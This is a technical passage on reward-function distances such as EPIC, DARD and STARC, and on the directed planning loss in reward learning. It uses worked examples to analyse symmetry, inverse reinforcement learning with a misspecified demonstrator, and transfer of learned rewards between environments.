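The two-sided guarantee helps explain why symmetry causes no trouble here. The worst loss for R₁, as a share of its range, lies between L·d(R₁, R₂) and U·d(R₁, R₂). The worst loss for R₂, as a share of its own range, lies between the same limits because d is symmetric. So neither loss can be more than U/L times the other, provided that each reward makes some policies better than others. Directed regret, which considers only optimal policies, has no such guarantee.

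### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures in the experiment where EPIC and DARD had almost the same correlation with regret. Most measures combined a canonicalisation, a norm for normalising and a norm for measuring. The environments had 32 states and 4 actions, and the researchers moved from one random reward to another in 16 steps so that some of the rewards compared would be similar. The table shows the correlation when normalising and measuring both use the L2 norm, as in EPIC and DARD, and the highest correlation for any choice of norms.

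| Canonicalisation | What it is designed to remove | L2 norm | Best norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | Shaping | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| Minimal norm, shaping only | Shaping | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| DARD | Shaping | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without the average over next states | Shaping | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | Shaping and S'-redistribution | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, STARC is clearly ahead. With the best norm for each method, its lead over DARD shrinks to 0.012, and a non-STARC distance has the highest correlation. That distance uses a norm weighted by the transition probabilities, which ignores impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution.

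However, STARC is less sensitive to the choice of norms. It beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations. With normalisation, STARC's correlation never fell below 0.70, while one poor choice of norms reduced EPIC's to 0.05. Without normalisation, even the VAL canonicalisation had a correlation of at most 0.17.

The set-up favoured distances that ignore impossible transitions. Each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states, but the rewards had random values for all 32, so most of each reward's values made no difference to any policy. A learned reward may also have arbitrary values for impossible transitions, but its values for possible transitions should resemble the true reward more than random numbers do.

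The experiment also used a different form of regret from the theorems. It considered only optimal policies and averaged the regret in the two directions, each as a share of the relevant range. A symmetric distance is well suited to predicting a symmetric average, so the correlations don't show how well STARC would predict regret in one direction, when one reward is learned and the other is the true reward.

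Skalse and colleagues ran a separate test on Reacher, the simulated robot arm. They estimated the STARC distance between the standard reward and four others, using the unhalved version, which ranges from 0 to 2.

| Compared with the standard reward | Estimated distance | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | Not known |
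| A random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 if unrelated |
| The negative of the standard reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but their values are far off. Two equivalent rewards should have a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which adds to the distance because the calculation sums absolute values. That can't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they make any pair of rewards look less related, which moves the estimate towards 1.41.

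The errors probably come from the value network, which has to learn the effect of the shaping before it can cancel it. EPIC needs no such network, and its estimates for equivalent rewards in PointMass were close to 0. In a large environment, a user can therefore rank rewards by estimated STARC distance but can't rely on the size of the estimate. Even the ranking is supported by only four comparisons, none of which involved a learned reward.

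### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The best use of STARC distances so far has been in proofs about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL method assumes that the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour by a rule f, but the real demonstrator follows some other rule g. If the true reward is R*, the method receives the policy g(R*) and returns a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate study how far R_h can be from R*, using the halved minimal-norm STARC distance.

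They call f ε-robust to g if a learner that assumes the demonstrator follows f, when it actually follows g, always learns a reward within ε of the true one. The learned reward must also be within ε when the demonstrator does follow f, and f must be able to explain any policy that g produces. They prove that if f is the Boltzmann-rational model, it is ε-robust to g exactly when following g amounts to following f for a reward within ε of the true one. The same condition applies when f models agents that earn a bonus for acting randomly.

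Some mistakes are harmless. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the hall favours better actions with strength β = 1, but the method assumes β = 2. The method then infers rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 0. Only the scale changes, so the STARC distance is 0, as it is for any error in β in any environment.

A method that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator can't have a small ε, even when the assumption is correct. In the hall, the demonstrator chooses door A under both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2). The distance between these rewards is 0.65, so ε must be at least 0.65.

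Small errors in the observed behaviour are more worrying. Skalse and Abate prove that if f is continuous, arbitrarily small changes to the policy can make the learned reward the opposite of the true one. For example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses each door about a third of the time when the rewards are 0.03, 0.02 and 0. Reversing the signs of the rewards changes these probabilities by at most 1.1 percentage points, which could be easy to miss in a small sample of demonstrations.

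This problem affects people who care a lot about which room the robot enters, as well as those who barely care. With rewards of 300, 200 and 0, the demonstrator almost always chooses A, and the choices look the same as for 300, 0 and 200. Setting a minimum size for the reward function wouldn't exclude the examples where the person barely cares, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them large without affecting behaviour. A minimum range of returns would exclude them, and the theorem doesn't cover that case, but a maximum range would also be needed to exclude examples like the one with 300.

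The most striking results concern errors in the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that if the method assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, no ε below 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. In their example, an agent can go to a goal directly or by way of a stopover. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for going to the stopover and subtract 1,000 from the reward for going from there to the goal. With γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With γ = 0.91, they make the stopover route worse by 10. Larger changes of this kind can reverse any preference between the routes, however close the two discount factors are.

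Errors in the transition probabilities matter just as much. Suppose an agent that tries to go right on a grid is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so demonstrations on this grid can't separate them. If the agent instead always moves straight right when it tries to, it gets 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed probabilities, even for one action in one state, again rules out an ε below 0.5.

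The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. If the demonstrator's discount factor differs from the one used to score the learned reward, there are two opposite rewards, at a distance of 1, that lead to the same demonstrations. The method returns the same answer in both cases, so that answer must be at least 0.5 from one of the two rewards. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. An error of 0.5 is still large, but the learned reward may retain some information about the true one.

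Directed regret leads to a similar conclusion in this case. For any policy, the loss under a reward and the loss under its opposite add up to the full range of returns. So whatever reward the method outputs, a policy trained on it loses at least half that range under one of the two possible true rewards.

STARC distances can separate harmless mistakes, such as a wrong β, from harmful ones. EPIC would not have been useful for this analysis, because the standard demonstrator models produce the same behaviour for rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, and the EPIC distance between such rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1. Under EPIC, all these models would therefore fail for every ε below 1, even with a perfect model of the demonstrator.

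These proofs are the strongest evidence that a symmetric distance can serve IRL. They repeatedly use symmetry and the triangle inequality to compare two rewards through a third. Symmetry is appropriate here because the question is how different two rewards can be when the data can't separate them, and either could be the true one. Robustness to mistakes about the demonstrator can still be asymmetric, even though the distance between rewards is symmetric. In their longer study, Skalse and Abate show that f can be ε-robust to g without g being ε-robust to f.

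The negative results concern the worst case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Some of these pairs need extreme values, such as the 900 and −1,000 in the stopover example. Skalse and Abate suggest that prior knowledge could exclude such pairs, for instance if the true reward is likely to be simple and the method prefers simple rewards. The theorems don't show how often a large error would occur with real demonstrators.

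## The learned reward is optimised and the true reward keeps score

In the proofs about misspecified demonstrators, either of two rewards could be the true one. Once a method has returned a reward, the agent optimises that reward, and the true reward serves only to measure how well the resulting policy does. Swapping the two rewards' roles can change the loss a great deal, even in the same environment.

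### One pair of rewards, two losses

Take an environment with one state, three actions and a single decision. Two rewards assign these values to the actions:

R = (1, 0.9, 0) and R' = (0, 1, 0).

If R is the true reward and the agent optimises R', it takes action 2 and gets 0.9 instead of 1, a loss of 0.1. If the two rewards swap roles, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0 instead of 1, which is the largest possible loss.

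With one state, EPIC's canonicalisation only subtracts each reward's average. With uniform coverage, the correlation between the results is 0.42, so the EPIC distance is 0.54 in either order. The halved STARC distance is also 0.54, because the next state is always the same and there is nothing to redistribute. In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues averaged the regret in the two directions. Here that average would be 0.55, which doesn't describe the regret in either direction.

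After canonicalisation and rescaling, every reward over three actions is a point on a circle, and EPIC depends only on the angle between two points. The circle divides into three arcs of 120 degrees, with a different action best in each. R' lies at the centre of the arc for action 2. R is 65 degrees away, which puts it 5 degrees inside the arc for action 1.

The learned reward affects the loss only through the arc it falls in, which determines the agent's action. The loss from that action then depends on the exact position of the true reward. R is close to the border, so mistakenly taking action 2 loses little when R is the true reward. That closeness doesn't reduce the loss when R is the learned reward, because the agent takes action 1 regardless.

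### The planning loss

Lazzati and Metelli give this directed loss a precise form. One use of a reward in their framework is to hand over a learned reward R̂ for someone else to plan with. The planning loss is then

P(R̂, R) = max J_R(π) − min J_R(π*),

where the maximum is over all policies π and the minimum is over the policies π* that are optimal for R̂. The first reward in the brackets is optimised and the second keeps score. If several policies are optimal for R̂, the formula assumes that the agent picks the one that is worst under R. In the three-action example, P(R', R) is 0.1 and P(R, R') is 1.

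The same formula appeared earlier in operations research, the study of decisions such as which delivery route to take. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) considers a planner who predicts a list of costs, picks the option with the lowest predicted cost and then incurs its real cost. The loss is how much that real cost exceeds the lowest one available. If several options tie for the lowest predicted cost, one version of the loss uses the one with the highest real cost. The usual error count in classification is a special case, with a cost of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds up the same kind of loss over a series of estimates and calls the total the best-response distance. It describes this as the weakest of its measures, because an estimate only has to get the best action right.

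The asymmetry comes from using one of the two rewards to choose the policy, not merely from having a true and a learned reward. Lazzati and Metelli also consider the largest error in the return of any policy, max |J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)|, which requires evaluating policies but not optimising the learned reward. They prove that this loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Here it is 1 in both directions, because action 1 is worth 1 under R and 0 under R'.

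### Failures that survive rescaling and tie-breaking

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the planning loss is a premetric. Their counterexamples show that it can be zero between different rewards, that it isn't symmetric, and that it violates the triangle inequality. They prove the same for a greedy loss, in which the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. With one state and one decision, the two losses differ only in how they treat ties.

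Some of these counterexamples depend on the scale of the rewards. The definition of soundness for STARC distances removes scale by dividing the loss by the range of returns under the true reward. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which studies how to learn a person's priorities from their choices, similarly reports average regret as a fraction of the typical range of utility available to that person. Other counterexamples depend on ties for the best policy.

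| Failed condition | Counterexample in the proof | What it rests on | Example with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, greedy loss | (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) | Scale | (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0) |
| Symmetry, planning loss | One reward has a single best policy; the other ties it with a second | A tie | (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0) |
| Triangle inequality, both losses | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0) | Scale | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9, 0) |

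In the first row, optimising (1, 0) loses 0.5 under (0, 0.5), and optimising (0, 0.5) loses 1 under (1, 0). Each loss is the whole of the available range, so dividing by that range makes both equal to 1 and removes the asymmetry. With one state and two actions, the rescaled losses are always equal, provided neither reward is constant. Both are 0 if the rewards favour the same action and 1 if they favour different actions. Without ties, an asymmetry that survives rescaling needs at least a third action.

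The asymmetry in the second row remains after rescaling. Take the rewards (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). An agent that optimises the first loses nothing under the second, but an agent that optimises the second may take action 2, which is worth nothing under the first. This asymmetry disappears if the agent breaks ties in favour of the true reward. But if ties were always broken that way, a learned reward of zero everywhere would have no loss, since every policy is optimal for it. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) gives this reason for using worst-case tie-breaking, which discourages methods from returning an all-zero reward.

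In the triangle counterexample, (0.5, 0) is half of (1, 0), so the loss from optimising (0, 1) is only half as large when (0.5, 0) is the true reward. The losses going through (0.5, 0) are therefore 0.5 and 0, which add up to less than the direct loss of 1. After division by the range, the total loss is 1 by either route and the inequality holds.

The examples in the last column show that the failures are real. All the rewards in them run from 0 to 1 and have a single best action. The triangle inequality fails, for example, when the learned reward is (0, 0, 1), a stand-in for the true reward is (0, 1, 0.9), and the true reward is (1, 0.9, 0). Optimising the learned reward loses only 0.1 under the stand-in, and optimising the stand-in loses only 0.1 under the true reward. But optimising the learned reward makes the agent choose action 3, which loses 1 under the true reward.

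### Why a STARC distance can still be symmetric

The planning loss looks only at policies that are optimal for the learned reward, whereas a STARC distance bounds the loss from the worst switch that the learned reward permits between any two policies. For a learned reward R̂ and a true reward R, call this worst loss

W(R̂, R) = max [J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂)] / (max J_R − min J_R),

where the first maximum is over pairs of policies for which J_R̂(π₂) ≥ J_R̂(π₁).

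In the three-action example, W is 1 in both directions. If R is true and R' is learned, the worst switch is from action 1 to action 3. R' gives both actions 0, so the switch doesn't lower the return under R', but the agent loses 1 under R. If R' is true and R is learned, the worst switch is from action 2 to action 1, which raises the return under R from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the return under R' from 1 to 0. The large loss in the first case doesn't depend on the exact tie in R'. If R' gave action 1 a value of 0.01, an agent could still switch from action 1 to a policy that takes action 2 one time in a hundred and action 3 otherwise, and lose 0.991 under R.

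If neither reward gives every policy the same expected return, the two-sided guarantee puts both directions between L·d(R, R') and U·d(R, R'). The two can differ, but neither can be more than U/L times the other.

Even with only four actions, the worst-case loss can depend on which reward is true and which is learned. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and the learned reward is (1, 1, 0, 0). The most an agent can lose is half the range, for example by switching from action 1 to action 2. Reversing the roles of the two rewards doubles that loss to the whole range, which the agent loses by switching from action 2 to action 3. A symmetric distance has to cover both values with one number.

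The condition that neither reward makes all policies tie is necessary. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, it permits every switch between policies, so the worst loss is the full range of true returns. If the two rewards swap roles, the true reward is zero everywhere and no loss is possible.

No such factor exists for the planning loss. Suppose we replace the 0.9 in R by 1 − ε, for some small ε. Optimising R' now loses ε under R, while optimising R still loses 1 under R'. If a symmetric distance bounded the planning loss from both sides, the larger loss would be at most U/L times the smaller, by the argument above. But the ratio is 1/ε, which exceeds any constant once ε is small enough. So no symmetric distance can be both sound and complete for optimal policies, even after division by the range.

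This limits Skalse and Abate's claim that it is justified to regard their STARC distance as the "right" way to quantify the difference between rewards. They base the claim on STARC being sound and complete, and on its equivalence to any other pseudometric with both properties. The proof of equivalence uses symmetry only to handle true rewards under which all policies tie. For other true rewards, even an asymmetric measure that bounded W from both sides would stay within constant factors of STARC. Giving up symmetry therefore gains at most a constant factor for someone who cares about all pairs of policies, while someone who cares only about optimal policies wants something that no symmetric distance can provide.

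### How hard the agent optimises

Which kind of regret to use depends on how close the agent will get to an optimal policy. Suppose the agent trains on R' until its return is within δ of the best possible. It must then take action 2 with probability at least 1 − δ, and at worst it takes action 3 the rest of the time, so its loss under R is at most 0.1 + 0.9δ. This bound is 0.19 when δ = 0.1 and reaches 1 only for an agent that has learned nothing.

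In the opposite direction, training longer does not prevent the loss. An agent that optimises R perfectly always takes action 1 and loses 1 under R'. The policy-pair loss therefore describes this direction fairly at every stage of training, but the other direction only at the very start.

Real training often stops before the policy is optimal. The systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* stopped policy training early based on the benchmark score, so their policies may not have been optimal for the rewards they trained on. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids optimal policies because its environments have long tasks and continuous states, where training any policy takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable. Instead, it compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large and varied set of trajectories, and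 argues that this is more informative than looking only at the highest-ranked trajectories.

The gap between the two directions also narrows when the agent deliberately randomises. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study agents whose objective includes a regularisation term, such as a bonus for acting randomly. They show that the loss from using the wrong reward is then a Bregman divergence, which is generally asymmetric. Under smoothness conditions, however, they bound it above and below by distances between the rewards.

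The most common bonus is β times the entropy of the policy. With this bonus, the loss in a one-step problem is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table shows the losses in the three-action example. For positive β, they include the lost bonus as well as the lost reward.

| Weight of the bonus, β | Optimise R', score with R | Optimise R, score with R' |
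|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With β = 1, the agent chooses almost evenly among actions, its policy changes smoothly with the reward, and a symmetric distance describes both directions well. As β falls, the agent increasingly chooses the action with the highest learned reward. A small difference in learned reward between actions 1 and 2 then determines which one it takes, and the gap between the two losses grows. The case for a directed measure is therefore strongest for powerful optimisers.

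### What symmetry costs and what it buys

A symmetric upper bound on the planning loss must cover the larger of the losses in the two directions. For R and R', the bound must therefore be at least 1, which overstates the loss by at least a factor of ten when R is the true reward.

EPIC's regret theorem gives an even looser bound. With uniform coverage and no future steps, it limits the loss to about 20 when R is the true reward and about 15 when R' is. Neither limit is informative, since no policy can lose more than 1. The bound also depends on the size of the true reward, which makes the limit higher when R is true, even though the actual loss is ten times smaller in that case.

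A symmetric distance can also rank learned rewards differently from the planning loss. Yu and colleagues write that a lower EPIC distance from the true reward indicates a better reward model. Suppose the true reward for three actions is R = (1, 0.9, 0). The learned reward (0.9, 1, 0) is only 0.09 from R, but optimising it loses 0.1 because it puts actions 1 and 2 in the wrong order. The learned reward (1, 0, 0) is 0.46 from R, but optimising it loses nothing. The more distant reward is therefore better for an agent that will optimise fully and can always take action 1. The closer one is better for almost any other purpose, since (1, 0, 0) gives actions 2 and 3 the same value.

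In return for the looseness, EPIC lets us compare two rewards through a third. In the example with the stand-in, someone who checked the stand-in by its planning loss would find an error of 0.1 and approve it. They would then approve the learned reward because it loses only 0.1 under the stand-in, although it loses everything under the true reward. EPIC gives a distance of 0.87 between the stand-in and the true reward, so someone using it would have rejected the stand-in at the first step. Gleave and colleagues' plan for inexpensive benchmarks relies on this kind of reasoning, which the planning loss can't support.

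A directed loss is also awkward to minimise. If the learned reward moves in a straight line from R' to the true reward R, the planning loss stays at 0.1 for the first 91% of the way and then drops to 0. A method that improves a reward in small steps gets no signal from such a loss, because small steps usually leave it unchanged. The EPIC distance falls all along the same line. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* describes the corresponding loss in operations research as generally non-convex and hard to optimise directly, and uses a convex substitute for training. Computing the planning loss also requires an optimal policy for the learned reward, which is the computation that reward distances were invented to avoid.

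Researchers can report both distance and regret. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* measures how far the learned priority weights are from the true ones and, separately, the regret of the decisions they lead to. It proves that if the absolute errors in the weights add up to at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε. Measuring the regret shows how much of this permitted loss actually occurs. The distance also matters in its own right to anyone who wants to interpret the weights.

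### Choosing one reward from many candidates

The direction of the loss matters most when a method must choose which reward to return. Suppose R and R' fit the demonstrations equally well, but the agent may lose 1 if the method returns R and at most 0.1 if it returns R'. The planning loss then favours returning R', whereas the distance between the two rewards gives no reason to prefer either.

Lazzati and Metelli extend this to a general rule of returning the reward whose worst loss, over all the candidates that might be true, is smallest. That smallest worst loss is the radius of the candidate set. The diameter is the largest loss between any two candidates, which is the most a method can lose by picking a candidate arbitrarily. For R and R' under the planning loss, the diameter is 1 and the radius is at most 0.1.

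This also refines the earlier framework of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, under which the data is sufficient for planning only if all the candidates lead to the same result. R and R' lead to different actions, so the data fails that test, but it is sufficient by Lazzati and Metelli's test for anyone who can tolerate a loss of 0.1.

If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, choosing the returned reward carefully can't help as much. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two candidates furthest apart, and let r be the reward the method returns. By the triangle inequality, the diameter is at most d(r₁, r) + d(r, r₂). By symmetry, the first term equals d(r, r₁), so each term is the loss from returning r when one of these candidates is the true reward. For the best choice of r, neither term exceeds the radius. The diameter is therefore at most twice the radius, so the best choice can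 reduce the worst-case loss by at most half.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the metric case with a simulated driver, Alice, who has preferences about objects on a three-lane road. They estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the answer could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas a value from an arbitrary candidate could be wrong by 1.64. Her actual preference is 0.39. For the plain L2 distance between rewards, Jung's theorem guarantees part of this gain, because the radius of the set of candidate rewards is always less than 71% of its diameter.

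Under the planning loss, the radius can be zero while the diameter is as large as the task allows. In the hall with three doors, suppose the demonstrator always takes door A. The candidates then include the reward that is zero everywhere, and a robot optimising that reward may take any door, so the diameter is large. The radius is zero because a method that returns any reward with door A as the only best choice has zero loss, whichever candidate is true.

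This proof depends on ties, because the diameter would also be zero without the candidates that tie door A with another door. The result doesn't depend on them, as the example of R and R' shows. As the 0.9 in R approaches 1, the radius shrinks towards zero while the diameter stays at 1. A more serious problem is that the perfect choices in the hall include (3, 0, 2), which is harmless only while door A stays open.

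The best reward to return may lie outside the set of candidates. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, the candidates are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Returning either one risks a loss of 1, while returning a reward that favours action 3, which neither candidate does, limits the loss to 0.5. They note that reward learning research had looked only for rewards that fit the data. They also give an example in which the best choice lies outside the candidate set under an ordinary metric, the largest difference between any two reward values, so the result isn't limited to asymmetric losses.

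Someone who can deploy a policy directly, without choosing a reward to optimise, can do slightly better again. Lazzati and Metelli discuss a pair of rewards of the same form as R and R', and suggest taking the two favoured actions with equal probability. With these numbers, an equal mixture would lose 0.5 if R' were true. The best mixture takes action 2 with probability 10/11 and action 1 otherwise, which limits the loss to 0.09 whichever reward is true. No reward can guarantee that an ordinary optimiser mixes its actions in that proportion, because an optimiser that is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one.

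## The same error in a different environment

The planning loss depends on both the reward the agent optimises and the environment it acts in. A learned reward of (3, 0, 2) for the hall with three doors causes no loss until somebody locks door A. A distance can depend on the environment without being asymmetric, or the reverse, so this example is not another reason for an asymmetric distance, even though the agent optimises only the learned reward in the new environment.

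### The argument from deployment

Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. The harm done by an error in a learned reward depends on the environment in which an agent optimises that reward.
2. A distance between rewards is useful only if it reflects that harm.
3. The environment where the agent will work (the target) often differs from the one where the method learned the reward (the source).
4. Therefore, the distance from the learned reward to the true reward should differ from the distance in the opposite direction.

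This argument is a reconstruction, because published work contains its premises but not its conclusion. Gleave and colleagues warn that a learned reward may encourage very different behaviour in even a slightly different environment, yet they chose a symmetric distance. Skalse and Abate prove how badly a learned reward can transfer, and they also measure the damage with a symmetric distance. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, discuss changes of environment but not whether a distance should be symmetric. They are also more optimistic, describing the reward learned by IRL as independent of the environment's dynamics.

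The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. In the hall, locking door A raises the loss from 0 to 2 when the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and the learned reward is (3, 0, 2). The loss rises by the same amount if the two rewards are swapped, so changing the environment has a large effect that is equal in both directions.

The premises do support a distance that takes the environment as a third input. This gives one distance for each environment, and each can be symmetric. Wulfe and colleagues built DARD with a transition model as the third input. The STARC distance that Skalse and Abate use depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The table sorts the measures by whether they are symmetric and whether they depend on the environment, assuming a fixed coverage distribution.

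| | Symmetric | Not symmetric in general |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the transition probabilities | EPIC | NPEC |
| Depends on the transition probabilities | DARD, STARC | Planning loss |

The conclusion also requires the premise that one reward is used to choose the policy and the other to score it. That premise is enough by itself, since the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gave losses of 0.1 and 1 in a single, unchanging environment. The environment still determines how large the two losses are and which is larger.

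### Taking an action away

Call those two rewards R and R' again, and suppose that action 2 is unavailable in the target.

| | Optimise R', score with R | Optimise R, score with R' |
|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 0.1 | 1 |
| Action 2 removed | 1 | 0 |

R' gives 0 to both remaining actions, so an agent that optimises it may take action 3 and lose everything under R. An agent that optimises R takes action 1 and loses nothing under R', so the worse direction is now the opposite of what it was in the previous environment.

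In both environments, R' wrongly fails to rate action 1 above action 3. When action 2 is available, an agent that fully optimises R' never has to choose between actions 1 and 3.

The full loss of 1 depends on how the agent breaks the tie. If it tossed a coin, it would lose 0.5 on average. Changing R' slightly to (0, 1, 0.01) removes the tie, and the agent then always takes action 3 and loses 1. The loss in the opposite direction is now only 0.01, but this is the full range of return available under the changed R' in the smaller environment. The two losses are equal when each is divided by its available range, as is always the case with one state and two actions.

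Three actions must remain for a flip to depend on neither ties nor scale. Let G = (1, 0.9, 0, 10) and H = (0, 1, 0, 0.9). The table gives each loss as a share of the available range, and the EPIC distance computed under uniform coverage of the available actions.

| | Optimise H, score with G | Optimise G, score with H | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions | 91% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Action 4 removed | 10% | 100% | 0.54 |

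Removing action 4 turns the safer direction into the more dangerous one, while the EPIC distance hardly moves.

Applying a directed measure only in the source would not solve this problem. With all three actions available there, the planning loss of R' is 0.1, which a developer might reasonably accept, but in the target the loss can be total. The developer needs to know both which reward the agent will optimise and which actions it will have.

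Symmetric distances also have problems in the smaller environment. If the coverage distribution still includes action 2, the EPIC distance between R and R' stays at 0.54. If it contains only actions 1 and 3, R' is constant and the distance is undefined. Changing R' slightly to (0, 1, 0.01) then makes the distance 1, while changing it to (0.01, 1, 0) makes it 0. The halved STARC distance between R and R' in the smaller environment is 0.5 in both directions, although the planning losses are 1 and 0.

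### Learning in one environment for use in another

The environments can also introduce an asymmetry, since learning a reward in environment X for use in Y may be safer than learning it in Y for use in X.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses among all three doors in the hall. How often it chooses each door shows how much better A is than B, and B than C. If a builder later bricks up door A and removes that action from the robot's controls, the learned reward still ranks B and C correctly. If the demonstrator instead has only doors B and C, it chooses B 88% of the time, which shows how those two rooms compare but gives no information about A. If the builder then adds door A, the learned reward for entering it could be anything.

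How door A becomes unavailable matters. If it is locked, the robot can still push on it and stay in the hall. That transition never happened while the door was open, so its learned reward can be anything, as Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If the learned reward were 100 for each push on the locked door, the robot would never leave the hall.

Once a method has returned a reward, the loss depends on that reward, the true reward and the target environment. The source environment affects the loss only by determining which rewards the method could have returned. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes a source and a target that share states and actions but have different dynamics. A reward that solves the IRL problem in the source need not solve it in the target, so the paper adds an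 assumption to make transfer possible.

Research on transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task to help with another, has long worked with ordered pairs of tasks, a source and a target. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) surveys ways to measure how similar two tasks are. One group of measures uses the reuse gain, which is how much knowledge from the source helps an agent in the target. This gain need not be the same when the two tasks are swapped. Visús and colleagues also note that a distance between tasks need not be a metric in the mathematical sense, as long as it ranks the tasks. Their definition compares several sources with one fixed target, so it never requires a comparison in the other direction.

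Even in this field, a measure that depends on two environments can be symmetric. Cody, Adams and Beling (2021), in *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation*, studied classifiers rather than rewards. One classifier recognised faults in a hydraulic actuator with 98% accuracy, but did little better than guessing after the machine was taken apart and rebuilt. To measure how far the data had shifted, they used both the Hellinger distance, which is symmetric, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not.

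If a robot in the hall chooses at random among the available doors, the Hellinger distance between the three-door and two-door distributions is 0.43 in either order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the two-door distribution to the three-door one is 0.41, but in the reverse order it is infinite, because the robot never moves into A in the two-door version.

EPIC's regret theorem is also one-way, even though the EPIC distance between rewards is symmetric. The theorem depends on K, which limits how far the coverage distribution under-represents the optimal policies' transitions. If we count only moves out of the hall, random behaviour with three doors gives each move a probability of one third, so K = 3 is enough for any policy with two doors. Random behaviour with two doors never moves into A, so no K works for a policy that takes the new door.

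### What demonstrations in the source leave open

Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems show how much one environment can leave undecided about the reward function, even when the method has a correct model of the demonstrator and is given the demonstrator's exact policy. The earlier misspecification results concerned a method whose model of the demonstrator was wrong.

Skalse and Abate prove two results by grouping together all rewards that would produce the same behaviour in the source. They measure each group's diameter with the halved STARC distance for the target, which cannot exceed 1.

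- **Different transition probabilities.** Suppose that S'-redistribution under the source's probabilities never changes the demonstrator's behaviour. If the target's probabilities differ at all, even for one action in one state, every group has a diameter of 1.
- **Different discount factors.** Suppose that potential shaping with the source's discount factor never changes the demonstrator's behaviour. If the target has a different discount factor, every group again has a diameter of 1, provided that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next.

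Both conditions on behaviour hold for optimal demonstrators, Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and demonstrators that get a bonus for acting randomly. The results therefore apply to all three kinds, however informative their behaviour is. In both cases, Skalse and Abate also prove that learning from demonstrations in the source environment cannot guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies in the target environment.

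The diameter is symmetric in the rewards but not in the environments, because the source environment determines the groups and the target environment determines the distance. The theorems therefore describe a risk that depends on the direction of transfer, even though the distance between rewards is symmetric.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the first result with the slippery grid described earlier, and the hall can illustrate it too. Suppose the source has a slippery floor, so that a robot aiming for A slips into B one time in ten, one aiming for B slips into C, and one aiming for C slips into A. The table compares the true reward with a learned one that fits the same demonstrations.

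| Robot aims for | True reward if it succeeds | Learned reward if it succeeds | True reward if it slips | Learned reward if it slips | Average under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 2 | 56 | 2.9 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 36 | 1.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

On the slippery floor, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0. On a dry floor, where the robot always succeeds, the learned reward is the exact negative of the true one and the distance is 1. The robot goes to C and loses 3, which is all it could have gained.

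Choosing a different reward from the same demonstrations can't remove this risk, because any policy loses at least half the range, here 1.5, under one of the two opposite rewards. The same is true with a misspecified demonstrator.

### How much a small change can do

A tiny difference between environments matters as much as a large one because the theorems put no limit on the size of the rewards. If the robot slips into B one time in a hundred, the learned reward for that slip has to be 596 to hide the reversal. If it slips one time in a thousand, the reward has to be 5,996.

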